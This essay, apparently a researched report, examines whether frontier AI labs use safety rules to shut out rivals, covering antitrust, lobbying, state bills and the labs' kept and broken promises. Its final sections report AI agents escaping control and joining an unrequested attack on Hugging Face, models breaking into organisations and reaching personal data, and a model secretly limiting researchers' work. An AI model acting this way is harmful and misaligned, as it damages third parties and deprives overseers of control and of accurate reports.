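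Nobody yet knows what thorough oversight of a frontier developer costs. The American Conservative states that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. If that is right, and a law required the same of every firm above the threshold in this example, a firm with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 40% of it on evaluation. A firm of that size would presumably need fewer evaluators, but the cost would not shrink in proportion to its size.

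Thresholds also become outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover many ordinary models, including those of smaller firms that may not be able to comply. Legislators can raise the threshold every year, but they have to remember to do it, and the firms already above it gain nothing by reminding them. The paper favors rules that cover whole companies, partly because a model's weights now change almost weekly.

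### Duties that open-weight developers cannot meet

A safety rule might require developers to watch for misuse, cut off abusers or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. A closed lab can do all of this, but the maker of an open-weight model cannot meet some of these duties, however much it spends. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that monitoring, for example, is often infeasible for open-weight developers.

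Exempting small firms protects them only partly, because most independent developers start from a larger company's model. If the duty to monitor or recall stops that company from publishing weights, a student who retrains them loses that starting point. In Stigler's terms, the rule restricts a substitute without directly regulating the small firms that depend on it.

A duty to be able to recall a model is hard for critics to dismiss because it may be exactly what safety requires. If a model can help a novice carry out a serious attack, the main thing wrong with publishing its weights is that its maker cannot withdraw them. Duties to test a model before release or to filter dangerous material out of its training data are more neutral, since an open-weight developer can do both. A lab that insisted on recall for every powerful model, whether or not tests had found anything dangerous, would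 be asking for more than the danger justified, and for something its open competitors could never provide.

### Liability for what others do

Liability for harm can reach a developer whom the audit rules exempt. Suppose someone downloads a model, retrains it and uses it for fraud. If the victims could sue whoever published the weights, the publisher would face a risk it could neither observe nor control. A closed lab can set terms for its customers, monitor them and show a court the records. It can also spread the cost of insurance over a much larger business.

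A legal shield can further favor incumbents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees. In return, they would be protected from ordinary lawsuits by victims of a customer's misuse. The scheme might reward careful companies, but if certification required monitoring, open-weight developers could not qualify and would have to compete against firms that did. The paper leaves the treatment of open models to the future regime, though it judged at the time that their benefits at the frontier probably outweighed the danger they added.

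Liability can also work against the large labs. Lawyers prefer to sue defendants with money, and a pseudonymous developer with no assets has little to lose. This may explain why some critics of the labs, including Sacks, favour liability over a system of approvals. Liability favours incumbents when the law holds publishers responsible for what strangers do, and probably burdens them more when it focuses on harm from a company's own service.

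### How slowing down can preserve a lead

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. Small firms don't take part in it, so exempting them is irrelevant. Pacing affects competition by influencing the order of the firms near the front.

Suppose the leading firm's best model scores 100 on some scale and improves by 10 points a year, while a challenger's scores 80 and improves by 20. The challenger catches up in two years. If an agreement limits both to 5 points a year, the challenger stays 20 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. But if the agreement sets a ceiling of 105 until researchers solve some safety problem, the leader reaches it in six months and the challenger nine months later, and the lead disappears. An agreement can therefore protect an incumbent's lead or erase it, depending on whether it limits how fast models improve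 or how capable they can become.

Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This will alarm readers worried about cartels, but it also has an innocent explanation, since no company agrees to slow down if that means losing its market to a less careful competitor. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that limits could cover the computing power used in training, how companies structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Most of these limits could either slow progress or cap it.

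### The antitrust problem and the waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. A few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause would look like an agreement to limit output, since its participants would be promising not to develop and release products.

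He distinguishes several versions of a pause. A lab that pauses on its own, under public pressure, has made no agreement and runs a fairly low legal risk. Labs that sign an agreement to pause run the highest. The risk falls in between if each lab contracts separately with an auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, because one lab's failed test would still restrict another's output. The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement.

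A safety defence may not help even where a court is willing to weigh benefits. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would make engineering dangerous. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might see catastrophic risk differently, since it falls mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because a losing defendant can owe three times the damage it caused.

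Amodei's September essay acknowledged the difficulty, and Holland & Knight quotes a footnote that mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as wanting "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Others describe a larger request. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that the waiver would let rival labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

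Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that requests for regulation and an exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells". Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the labs, objected that a small group of commercially aligned firms should not write the rules under the protection of a waiver. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver if the companies only wanted to talk about safety, which they had been doing for several weeks.

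Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar views from Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, and from Jonathan Kanter and Stanley Woodward, the former and current heads of the Justice Department's antitrust division. They say existing law leaves room for legitimate work on safety. A 2014 government statement already reassured companies that wanted to share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq adds that the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, and a pacing agreement needs permission for that coordination.

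El Financiero, a Mexican newspaper, suggests in *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) that the industry should first separate pacts that reduce risk from pacts that reduce rivalry. Sharing test methods and warnings belongs mostly to the first kind, while joint caps on computing power and agreed delays are much harder to defend. Pacts that reduce rivalry can lead to large fines. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhaust technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

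Some lawyers think an agreement could survive an antitrust challenge. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the labs made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and let slower releases follow.

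*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers ways to change the law. An existing statute protects joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could extend it to pauses that are tied to specific dangers, limited in time and subject to review. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a particular plan. The most direct solution would be a law ordering every frontier developer to stop at a certain point, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's November outline, which puts pacing into legislation, takes roughly this approach.

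A law limiting the pace of AI development could keep the leading firms ahead just as a private agreement among firms could, and none of them would be liable for it. But a legislature could hear from outsiders before passing the law, and the public would have the right to change its terms.

### What happened in other industries

The best numbers come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to firms of nearly every size. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the regulation caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that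 consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, not counting any gains in privacy.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg directly examined whether large firms benefited. They followed more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded the outside suppliers each one used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook increased their relative shares. Overall, both changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

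The study of apps shows that a rule without an effective exemption can hurt many newcomers in the way it would hurt the invented $5 million firm. An exemption might not prevent what happened with the websites, because their owners chose the suppliers and may have thought a well-known one would look safer to a regulator. A hospital or bank that had to answer for its AI system might likewise choose a large lab, even if the law exempted small suppliers.

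Google and Facebook also did not need to ask for the GDPR to gain from it. American technology companies lobbied to weaken it while the EU was drafting it. So the fact that a rule helps large firms is not, by itself, evidence that they wanted it.

American meat inspection is the older example, and critics of regulation often cite it. Gary Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (1992) traces the first federal laws to the 1880s, when a few Chicago companies began shipping fresh beef across the country in refrigerated railway cars and ruined many local slaughterhouses. The local firms accused them of selling diseased meat and pressed for inspection. On Libecap's account, the rule was first aimed at the large packers, but they benefited from it too. Germany and other European countries lifted their bans on American pork in 1891, after Congress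 passed an inspection law.

A stronger law followed in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the Chicago plants. Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the large packers welcomed federal inspection, especially where it bound their many small competitors. But they opposed some of the terms in Senator Albert Beveridge's bill, which would have made them pay for the inspectors and put dates on their cans. The packers defeated both provisions, and Congress gave the inspectors $3 million a year of public money. Kolko relied on testimony and letters, which are good evidence of what the packers wanted but not of how many small firms closed because of the law. The law also didn't cover meat sold within a single state.

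### Profit and protection in the same rule

A rule can do some good for health or safety and still reduce competition. The packers gained from inspection, but President Roosevelt's investigators had also found filthy conditions in their plants. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, came to a less absolute version of it. The American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective is expensive, and large companies bear the expense more easily. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove out many small ones.

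So the theory can identify who would gain from an AI safety rule, but not how dangerous the models are. Even if recall duties would help closed labs, open-weight models could still be dangerous. To decide whether the rule is worth having, a legislator still needs to estimate the harm it would prevent and what the public loses when competitors leave.

The theory is also a poor guide to motive, because a sincere firm and a cynical one would often ask for the same rule. A lab that believed its own warnings would want the rule to bind its rivals, since it would lose customers by slowing down alone and protect hardly anyone. A lab that only wanted to hurt its rivals would want that too. Only the sincere lab would also support a rule that gave the same protection without the commercial advantage, such as a ceiling on capability that let challengers catch up, or a release test that an open-weight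 model could pass.

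## What have the large labs lobbied for?

If the large labs were using safety to keep out competitors, their lobbyists would press for strict rules that smaller or more open rivals could not meet. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture more broadly, as industry influence that produces an outcome against the public interest. On that definition, rules can be captured by being too weak as well as too strict, so a lab that got a safety law killed would be guilty of capture, though not the kind Sacks complains about. Since 2022 the large labs have lobbied both for stricter rules and for weaker ones, in very unequal amounts.

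### Europe's open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act began in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and legislators later had to decide how to treat general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that a system like its GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, as Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* the following year. Altman recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate eight months after OpenAI gave this advice. The text that the European Parliament approved in 2023 no longer treated such systems as inherently high-risk, though OpenAI was far from the only company asking for that.

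In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace binding duties for the makers of these models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, stood to benefit. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become a shareholder and adviser there. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists his case as an example of the revolving door between government and industry.

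The final Act of 2024 requires makers of general-purpose models to produce technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Makers who publish a model under a free licence are exempt from the first two unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024 exceeded that threshold. Makers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

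European interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the Act by stretching the definition of open source and raising the computing threshold. Firms that publish weights gain most from a broad open-source exemption. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) includes open-source releases among the practices companies use to win exemptions and exploit vague definitions. The accusation of bending safety rules for profit therefore applies to Meta and Mistral as well as OpenAI.

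Independent developers fared fairly well in the European process. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and hardly any community project comes close to that.

### SB 1047 and the firms that fought it

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut down every copy they controlled, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued over mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

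OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's firm and many start-ups that its threshold excluded. Meta's objection had some merit. Anyone who published a covered model's weights would have remained liable for retrained copies until someone else spent at least $10 million on the retraining, which could have discouraged a company from publishing a very large model. The shutdown duty covered only copies within the developer's control, however, so the bill did not require open-weight developers to recall published copies, which they can't do.

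Anthropic first asked for amendments to the bill, mainly so that the state would punish bad outcomes and leave companies to choose their own precautions. The legislature accepted many of them. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He added that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI models "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge quote this as an example of how safety language can hold regulation back. OpenAI had also used the word "nascency" in comments to the US government in 2023.

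Yew and Judge take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished technology that helps people avoid a law from efforts, mainly lobbying, to change the law. They argue that safety tests can be a way to change the law, because a company that runs its own tests looks like the technical authority, and its voluntary commitments look like an adequate substitute for legislation. They do not claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere. Testing methods were immature in 2024, so Amodei's sentence could be both true and convenient.

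Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit meant to protect small developers. One of his reasons for the veto was that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Three of the richest AI companies in the world helped defeat a California bill that would not have applied to their start-up rivals. That is hard to explain if such laws protect incumbents, unless the companies expected something more favourable later. No comparable federal law had followed by the time California tried again.

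### Who falls below the 500-million-dollar line

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, which forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, even though it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December and negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53, which California had also passed in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result.

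| Law | Whom it covers | Positions of the large firms | Effect on open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Makers of general-purpose models, with added duties above 10^25 operations | OpenAI sought lighter treatment; Mistral favoured codes of conduct | Less paperwork below the upper line, no exemption from the added duties above it |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic mildly in favour after amendments | Publisher answerable for most retrained copies |
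| SB 53 (2025) | Developers using more than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI accepted it after passage | Must publish documents and report incidents, with no duty to recall |
| RAISE Act (final version) | Large developers, on a similar computing and revenue test | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it | Much as in California |

Start-ups and their investors have often said that such exemptions do not spare them, and under California's SB 53 they are partly right. Any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a full safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. A start-up that trained such a large model would therefore have duties under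 the law even if it had no revenue. The revenue test also counts affiliated companies, so a small laboratory controlled by a large firm counts as large.

Few start-ups can pay for a training run of that size today. As computing gets cheaper, more will reach the threshold unless the legislature updates it. Under California's law, a state department is to recommend updates each year.

Many more start-ups build products on other companies' models, and rules can reach them indirectly. Wei and colleagues heard of industry efforts to shift duties from the companies that develop general-purpose models to deployers, the businesses that use them. A former congressional staffer said a large company may also be enthusiastic about regulation because it wants the law to require what it already does, which would cost it little while competitors have to catch up. This applies to Anthropic and SB 53, since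 the company already published a safety framework and model reports. But publishing documents costs little compared with a 10^26-operation training run, so any competitor that can afford the run can also afford to publish them.

SB 53 also passes the test that separates protection from commercial advantage, because a developer can publish its framework, report incidents and still release the weights. Amodei has since claimed that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. This makes the company look less reluctant, but the public has only his account of the negotiations.

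### Audits, certificates and lawsuits

In 2026 the two leading labs endorsed rival versions of a safety bill in Massachusetts. Axios reports that Anthropic backed a version requiring independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and public reports on the findings. That version would also have let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. A few weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

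Twice-yearly testing would cost more than publishing documents, so the complaint that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs is stronger here than in California. But Anthropic was also asking for public findings about its own models and for an official who could take it to court. OpenAI avoided both. If the two companies had been acting as a cartel, they would have had no reason to endorse different bills.

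California's SB 813, as its backers drafted it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm that other people caused with their models. The non-profit Fathom promoted the idea, which resembles the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before doing certain audits and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. An incumbent that wanted lenient certification would prefer SB 813 without AB 1405.

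The most blatant request for lighter treatment came in Illinois. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was supporting SB 3444, a bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters such as the deaths of 100 people. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety reports and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. This protection would have been worth most to the companies with the most money to lose, and would have left people harmed by a disaster to bear the losses.

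### Anthropic's federal draft

Anthropic's reputation as the lab that asks for tougher rules suffered in autumn 2026, when a bill it had drafted for Congress leaked. The draft would have pre-empted significant parts of state AI law, replacing them with federal rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger from AI very seriously, wrote in his newsletter thezvi that the draft was stronger in some ways than an existing federal proposal and weaker in others. Because it would have cancelled so much state law, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

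Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a group that had campaigned for SB 53, made a more specific complaint. He wrote that some of the language seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems. He also thought that the draft set an "enormously high bar" for federal officials who wanted to block one, although he acknowledged that it contained good provisions. In June Amodei had publicly argued that the government should have the power to block releases. If officials could hardly ever use that power, Anthropic would get credit for proposing it at little risk to its business.

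Amodei replied to Calvin at length. According to thezvi, he conceded that the draft could have been handled better and took responsibility, but defended Anthropic's overall record. He listed decisions that had lost the company money or political favour, beginning with its work on SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular.

Supporting pre-emption is a change of direction for him. In June 2025 he wrote in the *New York Times* against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate then removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws that March, and Andreessen's firm wanted it too. A single national rule is useful to any company that sells in every state, and probably most useful to start-ups with no legal department. Whatever else is wrong with the draft, its pre-emption clause is a poor way to shut out newcomers,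 though a better way to escape stricter state laws.

The leaked draft also bears on Hot Air's allegation that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a very low definition of "frontier". The state laws that Anthropic has welcomed start at 10^26 training operations, which will be a hundredth of the frontier if the largest training runs reach 10^28. A threshold at one hundredth could therefore reflect a plan to catch small rivals or the reuse of an old figure. Its effect on small rivals would depend largely on whether it came with a revenue exemption. The bills a company endorses in public do not show what its lobbyists circulate in private, and Wei and colleagues note that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

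### The money on each side

American lobbying on AI grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Cheng and Tanglis, who found that 120% more lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2023 than in 2022 and that industry organisations had hired 85% of them. Senior European Commission officials held 77% of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 with industry.

Meta, which opposed SB 1047 and had the most prominent American open-weight models at the time, spent far more on federal lobbying in 2025 than either of the two labs that critics accuse of regulatory capture. Meta's disclosures for the year reported about $26 million of lobbying on all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

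The division is clearer in campaign spending. Leading the Future is the largest super PAC devoted to AI. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group opposes strict state regulation and targeted Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. For 2025, it reported about $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Andreessen co-founded, and a similar sum from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. It claimed $125 million in total, including commitments. Birhane and colleagues name Mark Zuckerberg among its founders, but Meta set up separate committees and had put about $65 million into them by early 2026, according to the *New York Times*.

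In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A believer in the capture charge would see this as an investment in a barrier to entry. By early 2026, though, several times as much money had gone to opposing new state rules, some of it from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, one of the labs said to want such rules. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation does not prove what OpenAI wants, but it suggests that the company's leadership is not united behind regulation.

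### What researchers have measured

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), whose abstract appears on Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and describes the injustices that captured rules would probably create. *Law Proofing the Future* cites him for three reasons to expect capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few hands. Determining whether capture has happened, and in which direction, requires evidence from people who watch policy being made or from the documents they leave behind.

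Wei and colleagues conducted 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked at the time for a company that developed general-purpose models. They were asked what AI regulation should achieve, what the companies wanted and how the companies tried to get it. Agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and influence through academics in 10.

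Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to want protection from competitors. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares in 2026. The second holds for firms that train frontier models from scratch, but it does not account for independent developers, who enter the market by building on models that others have published.

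Most interviewees also did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. According to the study, corporate accusations of capture sometimes seem to serve the accusers, and it cites Andreessen and LeCun among others. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common any practice is, but they show that informed outsiders were worried about the opposite of what Sacks alleges before the quarrels of 2025 and 2026.

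Birhane and colleagues tried to count instances of capture in 100 news articles. They developed a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and looked for them in each article. Experts had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two researchers read each article separately and then resolved their disagreements. The team found 249 instances of capture, and only 11 articles contained none.

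That number needs careful handling. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen identical labels for 21 articles, and their labels did not overlap at all on 35. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. The most common one outside public messaging is disregard for existing laws, including copyright and privacy law, which is misconduct but not capture in Stigler's sense. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' own collection and 3% of the Reuters sample, so the results depend heavily on which articles are chosen. The paper states that it does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

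The paper's most useful result is its count of the arguments that companies and officials used. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, that it amounts to red tape and that the national interest is at stake. Others were that regulators should wait until the technology matures, or that companies should regulate themselves. All of these favour less, later or softer regulation. The paper might have classed a campaign for strict rules in the name of safety under a heading such as "ethics washing", but such a campaign does not dominate the count.

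Written submissions to American agencies are narrower evidence but easier to check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They discarded very short comments and mass mailings, which left 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

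For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than other commenters, which counts against the claim that they overwhelm regulators with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. A small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. That conclusion does not cover private lobbying, and a company with access to a minister has no need to put its best material in a public file. The study also did not trace which of the submitted material changed a rule.

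### Strict rules for other people's models

The labs have sought tougher rules for others mainly where the issue of open-weight models overlaps with competition with China. Axios describes OpenAI and Anthropic, though they disagree about state laws, as united in warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI says it supports open models within a national framework but has not explained how that would work.

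Much of the argument concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI has warned policymakers about the practice, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, regards Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property. If Chinese companies did copy American models this way, they could offer comparable systems at lower cost. Defenders of open models fear that a crackdown would in effect restrict open-weight models generally, including those not copied from other models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

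Anthropic also campaigns for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Amodei says this position has hurt the company by causing trouble with industry partners it depends on. He also says that distillation is not a major commercial threat to Anthropic and that his concern is national security. Both statements may be true, but chip controls still slow the companies that publish some of the most popular free substitutes for Anthropic's product, and a small-firm exemption in California does not offset that.

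OpenAI and the large technology companies have mostly sought weaker rules for themselves in the EU, California and Illinois. Anthropic has asked for stricter rules in several states, usually with exemptions for small firms and duties that open-weight developers could meet, but it also softened SB 1047, and its federal draft would have overridden state protections. Neither pattern amounts to a campaign to regulate American start-ups out of existence. The best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is the labs' support for restrictions on foreign open-weight models, which compete with their own, though the argument about danger is also strongest there. Independent developers have a direct stake in that dispute, since Chinese models were downloaded more than American ones in the year to August 2025.

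## Have the large labs kept to the restraint they ask of others?

The labs' own conduct shows whether they accept the limits they ask of others, such as holding back dangerous models, reporting what goes wrong and slowing down when safety work falls behind. Most of the record of that conduct comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish.

### Promises made and withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building more powerful models. Without waiting for competitors to do the same, the company promised to pause training if those safeguards fell behind. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

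The change cost Anthropic nothing and spared it a potentially very large cost. According to thezvi, Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Under the new version, the company publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop", though Anthropic alone would decide whether that point had come.

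The usual argument against pausing alone is that a careful company would hand the lead to a less careful one. An independent developer can make the same argument for publishing weights, since somebody else will probably release a similar model within months. The cases differ because Anthropic can withdraw a model it has trained and a publisher of weights can't. But the labs are asking independent developers to hold back even when their competitors don't, and in February Anthropic declined to promise that it would do the same.

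Anthropic also wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, California's transparency law. Calvin, the Encode lawyer who criticised the company's draft bill, complained that this framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on models used only internally. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real". The company has an obvious legal reason to do this, because California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, but not for breaking a stricter policy of its own.

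Other labs have a mixed record on promises too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises to the US government that date from 2023. OpenAI did best, with 83% of the available points, and the average was about half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, so a firm with excellent security that it kept secret would score badly.

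OpenAI's high score does not cover a separate promise. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Kahn reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at the Seoul AI summit. Google denied the accusation.

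### Hidden limits and break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI researchers reportedly discovered that Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, was secretly limiting their work. According to The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, Anthropic reversed the change, but only by making the limits visible. The article is a hostile opinion piece that doesn't identify the researchers or explain what the limits did, so the details are uncertain.

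If the account is right, the secrecy is harder to defend than the limits. Amodei wants to slow the use of AI to improve AI, and restricting some kinds of research help might serve that aim. But a researcher who doesn't know that a model's help is restricted may publish wrong results about what it can do. The reversal probably cost Anthropic little money. The episode gave independent researchers a practical reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can quietly change after download.

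The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the main host of open-weight models, further damaged the labs' case. OpenAI, a closed lab, lost control of agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, later counted about 700 of them that had joined an attack nobody had asked for. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own systems were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

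Keeping weights private limits what strangers can do with a model but not what the model does during its maker's own tests, so the attack weakens any claim that closed development is safe in itself. It doesn't weaken the argument about recall, since OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew about them.

Other labs then found similar failures of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it described four models that had reached outside computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them gained access to an individual's personal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The two accounts may describe some of the same incidents. Anthropic blamed a testing environment mistakenly left connected to the internet,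 notified everyone affected, and suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training.

The companies differed in how openly they reported these incidents. According to KTVU, Google admitted on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. It did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic looked for its own incidents and published them, as it asks others to do. But it also told Congress in a letter that the faulty test set-up best explained the incidents and that they were not evidence that the models had bad goals. It later retreated from that explanation.

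### What the labs held back

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took most of the early market, and Claude came out the following March. The delay is hard to explain as publicity, since Anthropic had no share offering to promote in 2022. The evidence for how long the delay lasted and why it happened is Amodei's own word.

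The clearest recent case of restraint is Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 and announced a preview in April, but until June, by which time it had stronger safeguards, it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said many companies had used the time to secure their systems.

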